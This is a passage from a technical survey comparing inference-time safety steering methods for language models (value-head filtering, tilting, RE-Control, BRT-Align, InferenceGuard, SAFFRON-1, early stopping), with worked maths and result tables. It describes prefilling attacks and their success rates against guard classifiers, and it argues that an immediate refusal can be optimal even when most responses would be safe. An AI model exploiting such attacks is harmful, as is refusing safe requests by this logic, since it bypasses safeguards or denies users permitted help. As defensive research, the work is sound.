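where Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. With c = 0.5, tokens 1 and 2 pass and Z = 0.8. Their new probabilities are 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. Token 1 is still 5/3 times as likely as token 2, although it is much safer, because a filter leaves the relative odds of acceptable tokens alone.

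The decoder doesn't need to score the vocabulary to do this. At each step, the procedure of Einbinder and colleagues is:

1. Draw one token from the base model and score it. Keep it if its value is at least c.
2. If it fails, draw K − 1 more (39 in their experiments) and keep the first one that passes.
3. If all K fail, keep the one with the highest value.

The first accepted draw follows the filtered distribution exactly. An accepted candidate adds almost no computation, because the base model has to compute its hidden state anyway to continue after it, so only the steps run for rejected candidates are wasted.

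The fallback in the third step ignores how likely the surviving token is. In the example, 40 draws will practically never all fail at c = 0.5. At c = 0.95 they always fail, and the decoder picks token 1 nearly every time. A threshold set too high therefore makes the decoder search for the highest score instead of only filtering out low-scoring tokens.

The table collects the results.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average value |
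|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5000 | 0.3000 | 0.1500 | 0.0500 | 0.703 |
| Tilting, λ = 2 | 0.6796 | 0.2238 | 0.0829 | 0.0137 | 0.785 |
| Tilting, λ = 10 | 0.9678 | 0.0289 | 0.0032 | 0.00003 | 0.890 |
| ARGS, any w above 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| CARDS, target 0.5 | 0.5606 | 0.3364 | 0.1020 | 0.0010 | 0.752 |
| CARDS, target 0.8 | 0.9171 | 0.0745 | 0.0083 | 0.0001 | 0.874 |
| Filtering, c = 0.5 | 0.6250 | 0.3750 | 0 | 0 | 0.788 |

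The last column assumes that steering stops after this one token. Steering the later tokens as well would change the final safety rate.

### What tilting and filtering each optimise

Both rules try to stay close to the base model, and both measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)),

which is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as q favours tokens that p considers unlikely. They differ in what they demand in return.

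Tilting maximises λ × (average value) − KL(q‖p), and Mudgal and colleagues prove that the solution is unique. In the example with λ = 2, the tilted distribution scores 1.493 on this objective, the unchanged base model scores 2 × 0.7025 = 1.405, and the filter scores 1.352. Filtering is an inefficient way to raise the average value, because it achieves about the same average as tilting but with a KL divergence of log(1/0.8) = 0.223 instead of 0.076.

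Filtering minimises the same divergence under a stricter condition, that no token with a value below c may ever appear. Einbinder and colleagues show this in one line of algebra. For any q that obeys the condition,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖filtered distribution) + log(1/Z),

and only the first term depends on q. It is zero when q is the filtered distribution.

Tilting also solves the problem of staying as close as possible to the base model while keeping the average value at or above a given level. If that level is 0.5, the example already meets it with an average of 0.7025, so λ would be 0 and token 4 would keep its 5% chance. A filter with the same requirement, by contrast, forbids tokens 3 and 4 however good the alternatives are. In practice, decoders use a fixed λ, which tilts at every step whether or not the average needs raising. An adaptive λ would intervene less, but the experiments below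 don't include one.

Both objectives also treat each token separately, which is not the same as finding the best distribution over whole responses. With 0/1 labels and exact values, optimizing the tilting objective over whole responses multiplies each token's probability by 1 + (e^λ − 1)V(z) instead of e^(λV(z)). As λ grows, this approaches multiplying by V(z), the rule that FUDGE uses, which would give the four tokens probabilities of 0.6406, 0.2562, 0.0961 and 0.0071. Applied at every step with exact values, this rule produces only safe responses and keeps their relative proportions from the base model. No other distribution over only safe responses has a smaller KL divergence from the base model.

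### Why exact filtering cannot lower expected safety

Removing the lowest values from a set cannot lower its average. In the example, removing tokens 3 and 4 raises the average from 0.7025 to 0.7875. So the average value cannot fall when the decoder filters the choices for one token and then lets the base model finish the response.

Einbinder and colleagues extend the argument to a whole response by working backwards from the end marker. After the marker, the filtered decoder and the base model have the same label. One step earlier, filtering can't lower the average of those labels. The same holds at each earlier step back to the prompt, because later filtering has already raised the values being averaged or left them unchanged. The fallback doesn't lower the average either, since the best of several failed candidates is at least as good on average as one failed candidate.

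The same proof also covers any other rule that multiplies the base probabilities by a factor that never decreases with the value, because such a factor always shifts probability towards higher values. Tilting and CARDS both have this form, but ARGS doesn't, and it can lower expected safety even with a perfect head. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.3, and another has a probability of 0.4 and a value of 0.9. The prefix has a value of 0.54, but for any w below 1/3 ARGS always picks the first token, which lowers the value to 0.3.

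Filtering with exact values does much more than improve average safety. Einbinder and colleagues note that expected safety from any prefix the filter reaches is at least c. With 0/1 labels, every response would be safe for any c above 0, even 0.01, as long as the decoder finds an acceptable first token. The value of a prefix is the average of the values of its one-token continuations, so if a prefix has a value of at least c, at least one continuation does too. The decoder can therefore always continue. At the end of the response, the value equals the label, so a response labeled 0 would fail the threshold.

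Real decoders fall short of this because their heads make errors and they draw a limited number of candidates. At a prefix with a value of 0.01 where the next token decides the outcome, all 40 of 40 draws would be unsafe 67% of the time. A higher threshold keeps the decoder away from such prefixes, but it also makes the decoder intervene earlier, on more responses that would have recovered without help.

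### The rules compared with one head

In 2026, Einbinder and colleagues compared tilting, ARGS, CARDS and filtering on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. All four used the same value head and up to 40 candidates per token, so differences in their results come from the rules and their implementations. Filtering kept responses closest to the base model's on all three datasets, as measured by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. It balanced helpfulness and safety about as well as the other rules on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and better at some settings, but had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

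The next table gives results for filtering alone. The left column is the share of safe responses that the developer allows the filter to alter. A later section explains how this share determines the threshold. "Unchanged" is the share of all responses that stayed identical to the base model's.

| Allowed share | HH-RLHF: safe | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
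| 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.500 | 0.832 | 0.865 | 0.570 | 0.852 |
| 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.475 | 0.636 | 0.855 | 0.555 | 0.692 |
| 0.45 | 0.935 | 0.450 | 0.442 | 0.900 | 0.560 | 0.482 |
| 0.65 | 0.960 | 0.430 | 0.314 | 0.925 | 0.510 | 0.310 |
| 0.85 | 0.960 | 0.420 | 0.128 | 0.950 | 0.470 | 0.150 |

Without steering, 84% of responses were safe on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails, so the lightest setting made no measurable difference to safety on either dataset. At 0.45, the filter cut unsafe responses on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5%, but it changed 56% of all responses to do so. Since only 16% were unsafe to begin with, at least about seven in ten of the changed responses were already safe, even though filtering is more selective than the other rules.

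The drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret. The standard errors are about 0.035, and the judge is instructed to rate compliance with a criminal request as helpful and a safe alternative as unhelpful, so some of the drop is intended.

Einbinder and colleagues give exact figures for tilting at one setting, λ = 0.2:

| Dataset | Base model: safe | Tilting, λ = 0.2 | Filtering (allowed share) |
|---|---|---|---|
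| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.935 (0.45) |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.925 (0.65) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.935 (0.85) |

They chose these settings for a robustness test, to match the two rules on an estimated value constraint. The comparison is uneven because 0.2 is the weakest tilt they tried, while the filter changed 88% of responses on PKU-SafeRLHF. In the four-token example, a tilt of 0.2 would raise the average value only from 0.703 to 0.712. The standard errors are between 0.017 and 0.029, so only the PKU-SafeRLHF gap is clearly larger than chance would explain.

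The Llama judge that labelled the head's training data also labelled these test responses for helpfulness and safety. This affects the comparison between rules less than the absolute safety rates, because all four rules used the same head, but a rule that pushes harder towards high scores can also benefit more from the judge's mistakes. A separate reward model also scored filtering higher at a given similarity to the base response, but it measures overall quality rather than safety.

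Part of the filter's advantage in similarity may come from how the decoders use random numbers. The filter keeps the base model's first draw whenever that draw passes, so with the same random numbers it can reproduce a response word for word. Einbinder and colleagues report that the other three methods changed every response. This is expected for ARGS, which replaces sampling with a deterministic choice, but surprising for CARDS at its lowest target, where any token with a value above 0.335 passes automatically. The extra random draws CARDS uses to decide acceptance could explain it, if they shift all later draws. A fairer test would give every decoder the same random numbers for the same choices.

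A related problem affects their results on HH-RLHF when they separate safe from unsafe outputs. On the safe outputs, the other methods lost safety, helpfulness and similarity, while filtering lost little. But if a prompt has a value of 0.8 and the base model happened to answer it safely, a second unsteered sample would still be unsafe one time in five. Any method that writes a new response will therefore seem to do damage here, even if it only resamples. The results don't include the baseline needed to account for this, which is a second ordinary response from the base model.

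The filter works on some prompts and fails on others. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, gave advice on planning a heist. The filtered decoder began with the same words but then discussed jewellery appraisal. When asked how to make a crack pipe, the base model warned of the dangers, and the judge marked its answer safe. The filtered decoder began with a similar warning but then described how to make one. If the value estimates were exact, filtering could still make a single response less safe by chance, but it would not make responses less safe on average.

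With 40 candidates, the fallback occurred in fewer than 10% of responses at every setting except the most aggressive one on HH-RLHF, where it occurred in 68%. Using 10, 20 or 80 candidates instead had no clear effect on safety or helpfulness. On HH-RLHF, decoding slowed from 69 tokens per second at the least aggressive setting to 45 at the most aggressive, as the filter rejected more first draws.

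### Editing the hidden state along the gradient

A decoder can compute which direction to move the hidden state to raise the head's score, instead of scoring candidates. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, by Kong and colleagues (2024), introduced this approach as RE-Control. RE-Control treats the language model as a dynamical system, one whose state changes at each step, and adds a control signal to that state.

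Let h be the last-layer hidden state at the end of the prefix. RE-Control starts from u = 0 and repeats

u ← u + η∇V(h + u)

for a set number of updates with step size η. The gradient ∇V is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The model then computes its next-token probabilities from h + u. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) writes the result as softmax(W(h + u) + b), where W and b belong to the model's final linear layer. This means that

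q(z) ∝ p(z)e^(w(z)·u),

where w(z) is the row of W for token z. So the edit is also a kind of tilt, but the exponent comes from the output layer rather than from the value of the text after each token. The decoder saves the extra model step for every candidate, and in exchange it never checks whether the tokens it has made more likely are actually safer.

The edited state also doesn't correspond to any real text. If an edit raises the head's score from 0.4 to 0.9, the prefix and its value stay the same. The higher score is useful only if states that the head rates highly also lead the model to write safer tokens.

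The direction of the gradient also depends on the form of the head. For a linear probe σ(a·h + b) with current score v, the gradient is v(1 − v)a. This always points along a, so the method only adds a fixed vector in varying amounts. With non-linear layers, the direction can vary to suit the context. The factor v(1 − v) also falls from 0.25 at a score of 0.5 to 0.0099 at 0.01, so the push is very weak when the predicted danger is greatest. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability removes this factor.

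The paper on importance sampling reports that Kong and colleagues trained the value function on 349,000 prompts from a dataset of human preferences, and it lists the storage and training time as drawbacks. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) adds that the method depends heavily on an accurate value function and that local edits may not align the response as a whole. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a successor that trains the value function on preferences, reports results consistently better than RE-Control's and comparable to those of DPO, a fine-tuning method. Its step size and number of steps still need careful tuning, and the best settings may vary between domains.

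### BRT-Align and the worst future state

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) changes both what the head estimates and how the decoder edits the state. Its method, BRT-Align, borrows from the control of aircraft and robots, where engineers compute the backward reachable tube (BRT), the set of states from which a system will end up in failure.

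The method starts with a classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, that gives the probability that a text is offensive. One minus this probability is the safety score sₜ of the text up to token t. (Karnik and Bansal subtract a further 0.5, so their numbers are 0.5 lower than those here.) The head's target is close to the lowest score from the current token to the end of the response:

Vₜ = (1 − γ)sₜ + γ min(sₜ, Vₜ₊₁), with γ = 0.99.

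At the last token, the target is the score itself. Suppose a response has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because it insults someone and then apologises. From the last token to the first, the targets are 0.7, 0.3, 0.305 and 0.311, so the head should give a warning at the first token even though the finished text passes. Karnik and Bansal also train a simpler version, SAMPLE-BRT-Align, that copies the final score, here 0.7, to every token.

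The method assumes greedy decoding, in which each prefix has only one continuation. "Worst" therefore means the lowest score along that continuation, and the head does not learn the average or the worst over all possible continuations. The factor γ also makes a low score affect the target less the further away it is. If the scores are 0.9 except for a dip to 0.3, the target falls below 0.5 only within about 40 tokens of the dip.

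The head reads layer 20 and has hidden layers of 16,384 and 64 units. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, that is about 68 million weights, twice as many as the value-filtering head. When the head's estimate is above a threshold, the decoder leaves the hidden state unchanged. Otherwise it samples random perturbations of length at most R, scores the hidden state with each one added, and applies the best. This is faster than RE-Control, mainly because it doesn't compute a gradient.

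Karnik and Bansal trained the heads on BeaverTails prompts with each model's own responses, then tested them on BeaverTails and two other datasets. The table shows results for the version trained to predict the worst future state. They retrained RE-Control for the comparison, using layer 20 and the same safety score. "Repaired" is the share of originally offensive responses that became inoffensive.

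| Model | Safe, no steering | Safe, RE-Control | Safe, BRT-Align | Repaired, RE-Control | Repaired, BRT-Align | Seconds per response, RE-Control / BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.920 | 0.932 | 0.968 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.901 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 5.8 / 0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.966 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 4.1 / 1.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 3.3 / 1.0 |
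| gpt-oss-20b | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 11.7 / 2.4 |

BRT-Align clearly outperformed RE-Control in these tests, though RE-Control may not have performed as well as it can. For Qwen2 and Llama2, the selected step size was the largest in the search range, so a larger one might have worked better. For Llama2, the repaired share also had a standard deviation of 0.26 across five training runs.

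It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning the worst future state. Over all prompts, SAMPLE-BRT-Align was about as safe as the full version on every model. On the originally offensive responses, the two were close for four models and differed greatly only on Falcon-7B, with 0.29 repaired against 0.54.

Karnik and Bansal's figures suggest that steering alters some harmless responses, although they describe it as minimal and say that it leaves such responses untouched. On Llama2-7b, the monitor passed only 75% of safe responses, and steering used the same threshold, so it would have altered about a quarter of them. On Qwen2, steering repaired 85% of offensive responses, which should have cut their share from 8% to about 1.2% if the others had stayed inoffensive. However, 3.2% of the steered responses were offensive. The two figures come from different sets of training runs, but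 the gap suggests that steering made some inoffensive responses offensive.

The edits were also large. For Qwen2, the chosen radius was 100, while the longest hidden state at that layer had a length of 80. The rule selects for the best score rather than the smallest sufficient perturbation. On all five models, steered responses to the originally offensive prompts were less coherent than those from RE-Control. In one example, Llama2 avoided a passage about sexual violence by generating an instruction to the reader to imagine being a "5000mm snowstorm".

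As in the comparison of token rules, one model supplied both the training targets and the test labels. Here it was a classifier for offensive language, which may not flag dangerous instructions that are politely worded.

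## Using the score to search among passages or stop a response

A decoder can also let the base model write several alternative passages of, say, 32 tokens, score each one at its last token, and continue from the highest-scoring one. Scoring 40 candidates at each of 32 tokens takes 1,280 evaluations, while scoring 40 whole passages takes 40. The base model has to process 1,280 candidate tokens either way. Scoring whole passages therefore saves a lot of computation when the scorer is a separate language model, but little when it is a value head.

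The more useful advantage for a value head is that passages differ more in value than single tokens do. With exact values, the changes from one token to the next are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the change at each token has a standard deviation of 0.02, the change over 32 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √32 = 0.11. If a head's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and everything is normally distributed, the head would put two tokens in the right order 62% of the time and two 32-token passages 87% of the time.

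The drawback of choosing among passages is that the decoder can discard a bad token only after it has written the whole passage. Suppose that at every position one next token in ten ruins the response. An exact token filter would discard each bad token immediately and need about 36 draws to write 32 good ones. A 32-token passage written without the filter contains no bad tokens with probability 0.9³² = 0.034, so the decoder would have to write about 29 passages, or 930 tokens, to get a clean one. The decoder must also hide the text from the user until it has chosen a passage.

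The decoder cannot return to a passage it has dropped. Hariri and colleagues point out that pruning is safe only if the check never rejects a prefix that could still end well, which learned values generally do not guarantee.

### The safety budget in InferenceGuard

InferenceGuard, the system by Ji and colleagues, gives each response a safety budget of 10. A separate cost model scores the text for harm as it grows, and the decoder subtracts each cost c from the remaining budget z:

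z ← (z − c)/γ, with γ = 0.999.

Dividing by γ makes later costs count slightly less. With costs of 2, 0 and 5, a budget of 10 becomes 8.01, then 8.02, then 3.02. A response that uses up its budget receives a large penalty in place of its ordinary task cost, which measures how badly it answers the request.

The critic takes as input the base model's last hidden state, its stored attention keys and values, and z. Its first output estimates the probability that some budget will be left at the end, and its second estimates the final task cost. Ji and colleagues trained both on five responses from the base model to each training prompt. The first output is therefore a value in the usual sense, with "finished within budget" as the outcome label. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the value-filtering head.

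For a response of up to 128 tokens, the search has four rounds:

1. Write 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. If the critic gives a continuation a chance of more than 0.5 of staying within budget, score it by its predicted task cost. Otherwise give it the penalty.
3. If every continuation gets the penalty, try again, barring each token from the positions where it appeared in the failed attempts.
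4. Keep the best 32 continuations and extend them in the next round.

In the last round, the actual budget and task cost replace the critic's estimates, and the decoder returns the best finished response.

Because the cut-off is 0.5, the search treats a passage with a 51% chance of staying within budget as no more dangerous than one with a 99% chance, and prefers whichever is expected to lead to the better answer. Later rounds can often keep the response within budget after a riskier choice, but a choice made in the last round can't be corrected. The rule in step 3 can also damage the language, because 128 failed attempts will have used up most of the natural words at each position. For example, one of the published refusals contains the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

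The decoder has to look ahead because the budget doesn't affect the choice of token until it runs out, and by then the decoder can no longer recover. Ji and colleagues found that adding the budget to ARGS and RE-Control, which work token by token, was ineffective for this reason.

### The "almost sure" theorem

Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best possible decoder stays within budget with probability 1. In their central argument, every response that overruns its budget has infinite cost. If such a response had any chance of appearing, the decoder's expected cost would be infinite, so a decoder with finite expected cost has zero probability of producing one.

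The theorem has four main conditions:

- Some decoder with a finite expected cost must exist.
- The decoder in use must minimise the expected cost exactly.
- Safety costs must never be negative, so that a response cannot earn back budget it has spent.
- The hidden states must carry all the information needed to reproduce the costs and the next states, and the costs and transitions must meet some standard technical requirements, such as bounded task costs for any finite penalty.

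The first condition is easy to meet, since a decoder that always gave a harmless refusal would normally satisfy it. The second is hard because InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty, a critic that makes errors and a limited number of samples. With a penalty of 100, a 1% risk of overrunning adds only 1 to the expected penalty, and a better answer might be worth that much.

The third condition may not have held in the experiments either. Ji and colleagues report average costs of around −3 for Beaver-7B-v3, so the cost model evidently gives some text negative scores. Unless the budget excluded those scores, the negative scores of harmless sentences could offset the positive scores of harmful ones.

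### The measured safety rates

The tests used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and two base models: Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. A response counted as safe if it stayed within its budget of 10. Best-of-N generates N complete responses and keeps the best one.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: safe | Seconds per response | Beaver-7B-v3: safe | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
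| No steering | 29.47% | 1.1 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N with the budget (N = 500 for Alpaca, 200 for Beaver) | 65.74% | 145 | 97.76% | 58 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 65 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 71 | 100% | 39 |

The theorem describes an exact minimiser, whereas InferenceGuard is a search that can fail, so the 91.04% doesn't contradict it. When both attempts at a passage find nothing acceptable, the algorithm continues with what it has. If only one continuation in a hundred is safe at some point, all 128 samples will be unsafe 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸), and a second batch with the same odds would still leave a failure rate of 8%. Such cases are probably common with Alpaca, which stays within budget less than a third of the time on its own. Beaver does so 76% of the time, so the search nearly always has something safe to choose.

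By the same reasoning, the 100% is a result for one set of prompts. It doesn't show that the conditions of the theorem held.

The critic added about three percentage points on Alpaca and 0.3 on Beaver, so most of the improvement came from the search and the cost model. The test used the same cost model to label responses as safe, so it could not detect that model's errors. Short answers also stay within a cumulative budget more easily, and Ji and colleagues say ARGS stayed safe largely because its responses were very short.

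The search that produced the gain on Alpaca took about 65 times as long as ordinary generation. Over four rounds of 128 passages each, the base model writes up to 16,384 tokens to produce 128 tokens of output.

### Pruning passages with SingProbe

Ant Group tested whether SingProbe's scores could identify bad passages before the base model finished the response. The researchers picked 16 prefixes, each a query with a safe opening, for which three to five of eight earlier rollouts were unsafe. They sampled 24 different 64-token passages from each prefix, which gave 384 branches, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each passage. Ling-3.0-flash then finished every branch eight times, and a separate guard model judged the 3,072 responses.

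The simulated decoder removed the branches with the worst scores. The "perfect knowledge" column shows the result of instead removing the branches with the most unsafe rollouts.

| Share of branches removed | Unsafe rate: random removal | SingProbe | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | about 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90% | about 0.76 | about 0.22 | near 0 |

A rate of 0.53 may look like a modest result for perfect knowledge, but almost no improvement on it is possible. The best case is that every rollout from the removed half is unsafe. If r is the unsafe rate in the half that remains, then

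0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r = 0.76, so r = 0.52.

SingProbe came within 0.01 of this limit, so about 99% of the rollouts from the branches it removed were unsafe. This is a strong result, but the task was fairly easy because many of the bad branches probably contained visible harm after 64 tokens, which the probe could detect without forecasting.

Removing 90% is a harder test of the ranking, because the decoder must find the few branches likely to end well. About 38 branches remain, and their average value is 0.78 when SingProbe chooses them. The perfect-knowledge figure is somewhat too high, because it uses the same eight rollouts to choose the branches and to score them. For example, a branch with a true value of 0.8 has a 17% chance of producing eight safe rollouts and looking perfect.

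The starting rate of 0.76 is unexpectedly high, because the selected prefixes had an unsafe rate between 0.38 and 0.63 in their first rollouts and ordinary sampling of passages should not change the average. The requirement that the 24 passages be different may explain the increase. Refusals often use the same words, so dropping duplicates would remove more safe passages than unsafe ones. If so, 0.76 is higher than the actual risk when decoding from these prefixes.

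Pruning can also help most on prefixes with mixed outcomes. Across the 500 prefixes of Ant Group's forecasting test, only 12% of rollouts were unsafe. The simulation also appears to rank all 384 branches together, so dropping most of the branches from the most dangerous queries could improve its average. A live decoder has to answer every query and can only compare the branches of one prefix. It would also prune repeatedly as the response grew, which the simulation did not include.

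### The cost of repeated scoring

Searching takes much more computation when the scorer is itself a language model. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SAFFRON-1* with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model has to continue. The base model, Llama 3 8B, wrote at most 32 new tokens, and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored the text.

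With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, Best-of-N reduced the attack's success rate to around 0.5. Beam search left it at about 0.7, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the tree of continuations more selectively, left it at about 0.8. Both tree searches use the classifier to score many unfinished texts, whereas Best-of-N uses it once per finished response. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra classifier calls and name the problem the exploration–efficiency dilemma. Another likely cause is that a classifier is more accurate on a finished response than on its first few words.

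They also varied how many continuations beam search tried from each prefix. Going from two to four lowered the attack's success rate from 0.781 to 0.562 but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. They conclude that more exploration is less efficient, using the measure

log(compute limit ÷ compute used) ÷ attack success rate.

This conclusion depends on the limit of 500 trillion they set for beam search. With a limit above about 3,800 trillion, four continuations would score better than two. The success rates also match 25 and 18 successes in 32 attempts, so the test was small. The comparison with Best-of-N at equal computation is better evidence.

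Qiu and colleagues address this with SAFFRON-1, a model that reads only the prefix and scores every token in the vocabulary in a single call. An ordinary scorer reads the prefix plus one candidate and returns one number, so 40 candidates need 40 calls. They made SAFFRON-1 by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 1B on four million scores that the original classifier had given to prefixes of HH-RLHF text. At each position, the training corrects only the score of the token that came next in the text.

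Tokens that never occur in the training text get unreliable scores, so the search excludes them by considering only tokens to which the base model assigns a high probability. It also stores the shared beginnings of competing responses once, so neither model has to process them again.

At equal computation, the attack succeeded on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, 89.7% of the time without a defence, 75.8% with beam search, 58.2% with Best-of-N and 40.9% with SAFFRON-1. SAFFRON-1 is trained on scores for the text so far, so it also learns to detect harm one token ahead and does not estimate how the response will end.

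A value head could use the same design. It would read the state at the end of the prefix and return a value for every possible next token, so the base model would not have to run an extra step for each candidate. With 4,096 numbers per state and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, even a single linear layer would have about 525 million weights. The head would also have to predict the effect of a token that the base model had not yet processed, which is probably harder than reading the state after the model has processed it.

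InferenceGuard's results suggest that scoring less often also helps. The method scores each continuation only once every 32 tokens, and it beat Best-of-N on Alpaca in half the time.

### When to stop

A decoder can also stop the response and refuse, pass the question to a person or call a more capable model. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give this fallback a fixed worth a, on a scale where a good response is worth 1 and a bad one 0. Their rule is to stop as soon as the value falls below a. If the decoder abandons a share α of responses and a share S of the others turn out well, the average result is

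αa + (1 − α)S.

In the small tree from the first section, the prompt has a value of 0.8, token A leads to 0.5 and token B to 0.9. With a = 0.6, the decoder stops after A and continues after B. The average result is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.825, compared with 0.8 if it never stops. Unsafe responses fall from 200 in a thousand to 75, but the decoder also replaces 125 responses that would have been safe with the fallback.

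The right threshold a depends on how bad an unsafe response is. Suppose a safe response is worth 1, a refusal 0 and an unsafe response −9. Continuing is then worth V − 9(1 − V) on average, which is negative when V is below 0.9, so a should be 0.9. The example prompt starts with V = 0.8, so the decoder should refuse it immediately, even though four in five responses to it would be safe.

That calculation assumes that the operator must either refuse now or show the user whatever the model writes next. If the operator can hide the text until a reliable check of the finished response, it can show the response when it is safe and refuse otherwise. The average result is then 0.8 instead of 0. Early stopping is therefore most useful when users see the text as it is written, or when computation is scarce. Hariri and colleagues note that stopping reduces computation only if it happens during generation,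 because rejecting a finished response saves none.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact values, their rule is never worse on average than always finishing the response or deciding only at the prompt. It can be worse than deciding at one fixed later point, because a response with a low value may recover. Suppose that a = 0.6 and that the token after A settles the outcome, with equal chances of 1 and 0. Stopping at A is worth 0.6. Waiting for one more token is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, since the decoder can still stop if the outcome will be 0.

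For safety, waiting is worth that much only if the decoder can withhold the bad token. If the user has already read something harmful, the fallback comes too late, and waiting may be worth only 0.5. Davidov and colleagues keep a fixed throughout the response and suggest, as future work, letting it vary with the text.

They also prove that the rule is the best possible when the base model is itself optimal, but this case is of little use for safety. An optimal model would give a safe response whenever one exists, and refusing is nearly always a safe option, so the model would almost never need to stop.

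### Stopping in experiments

Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, with wrong answers standing in for unsafe ones. Davidov and colleagues trained a two-layer network on the last layer's hidden states, with copied outcome labels and ordinary cross-entropy. They compared stopping at any token with deciding at the prompt or after a fixed number of tokens. The table gives results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when the system abandons 90% of its attempts.

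| Base model | Correct, no stopping | Best method at the prompt | Best method at a fixed later token | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The last three columns count only the answers the system finished. The gap between the prompt column and the last column shows that the network learned something from the response as well as from the difficulty of the question.

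The rule reaches these accuracies by stopping many attempts that would have been correct. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3-mini gets 16 right when every attempt runs to the end. At the 90% setting, it finishes ten attempts and gets about six right, so the rule loses about ten correct answers. That makes sense only if a better solver takes over the other 90 problems. Stopping also cannot improve the answers that the model does finish.

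On average, the network stopped responses in their first half. When it stopped 10% of responses, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding at the prompt, and when it stopped 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many.

A stopping rule can also work despite errors in the score that would ruin a choice between tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, Davidov and colleagues added random noise as large as the natural spread of the responses' lowest scores. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 2%, though results on the harder OlympiadBench were more sensitive to noise. A stopping rule mainly has to separate good responses from bad ones across many prompts, so a high AUC is better evidence that a head can stop responses well than that it can pick tokens well.

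The one safety test ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for provoking offensive text. When the system stopped 30% of responses, none of those it finished were toxic. The best alternative, which asked the model to assess itself, had to stop 60% to get the same result. If a fifth of the openings served as the test set, as in the mathematics experiments, the result is based on about 70 finished responses, and the true toxicity rate could still be as high as 4%.

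## How estimation errors change what gets written

The worked examples for the decoding rules used exact values. A real head is off by some amount on every candidate, so the decoder draws its next token from a slightly wrong distribution. The usual measure of how wrong it is is the total variation distance,

TV(q, q̂) = ½ Σ |q(z) − q̂(z)|,

where q is the distribution the rule would give with true values and q̂ the one it gives with estimates. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that q and q̂ give to any set of tokens. With a distance of 0.1, for example, the chance that the next token opens a refusal can differ by at most ten percentage points.

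### The worst case for one token

A filter only checks whether a token's estimate reaches the threshold c, so an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of c. If no estimate is off by more than η, this can't happen to tokens whose true value is further than η from c.

Let Z be the total base probability of the tokens that should pass. If errors remove tokens with total base probability r, those tokens lose their whole share of the filtered distribution, and the distance is r/Z. If errors admit tokens with total base probability a, the newcomers take a share of a/(Z + a). Einbinder and colleagues also work through the mixed cases and show that the worst possible distance is the larger of

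M₊/Z and M₋/(Z − M₊ + M₋).

Here M₊ is the base probability of the tokens with values from c up to c + η, and M₋ is the base probability of the tokens with values from c − η up to c.

Tilting has no safe zone, because every estimate affects a weight. An error of at most η multiplies a token's weight by a factor between e^(−λη) and e^(λη). The odds of any set of tokens can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(2λη), which happens when the head overestimates everything in the set and underestimates everything else. A change in odds of that size moves a probability furthest when it starts at 1/(1 + e^(λη)) and ends at e^(λη)/(1 + e^(λη)). The difference is

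(e^(λη) − 1)/(e^(λη) + 1) = tanh(λη/2),

or roughly λη/2 when the error is small. Einbinder and colleagues prove the same limit by a longer route and show that it is sharp. An error that all the candidates share cancels out in tilting, so η only has to cover the differences between their errors.

### The four tokens again, with errors of 0.1

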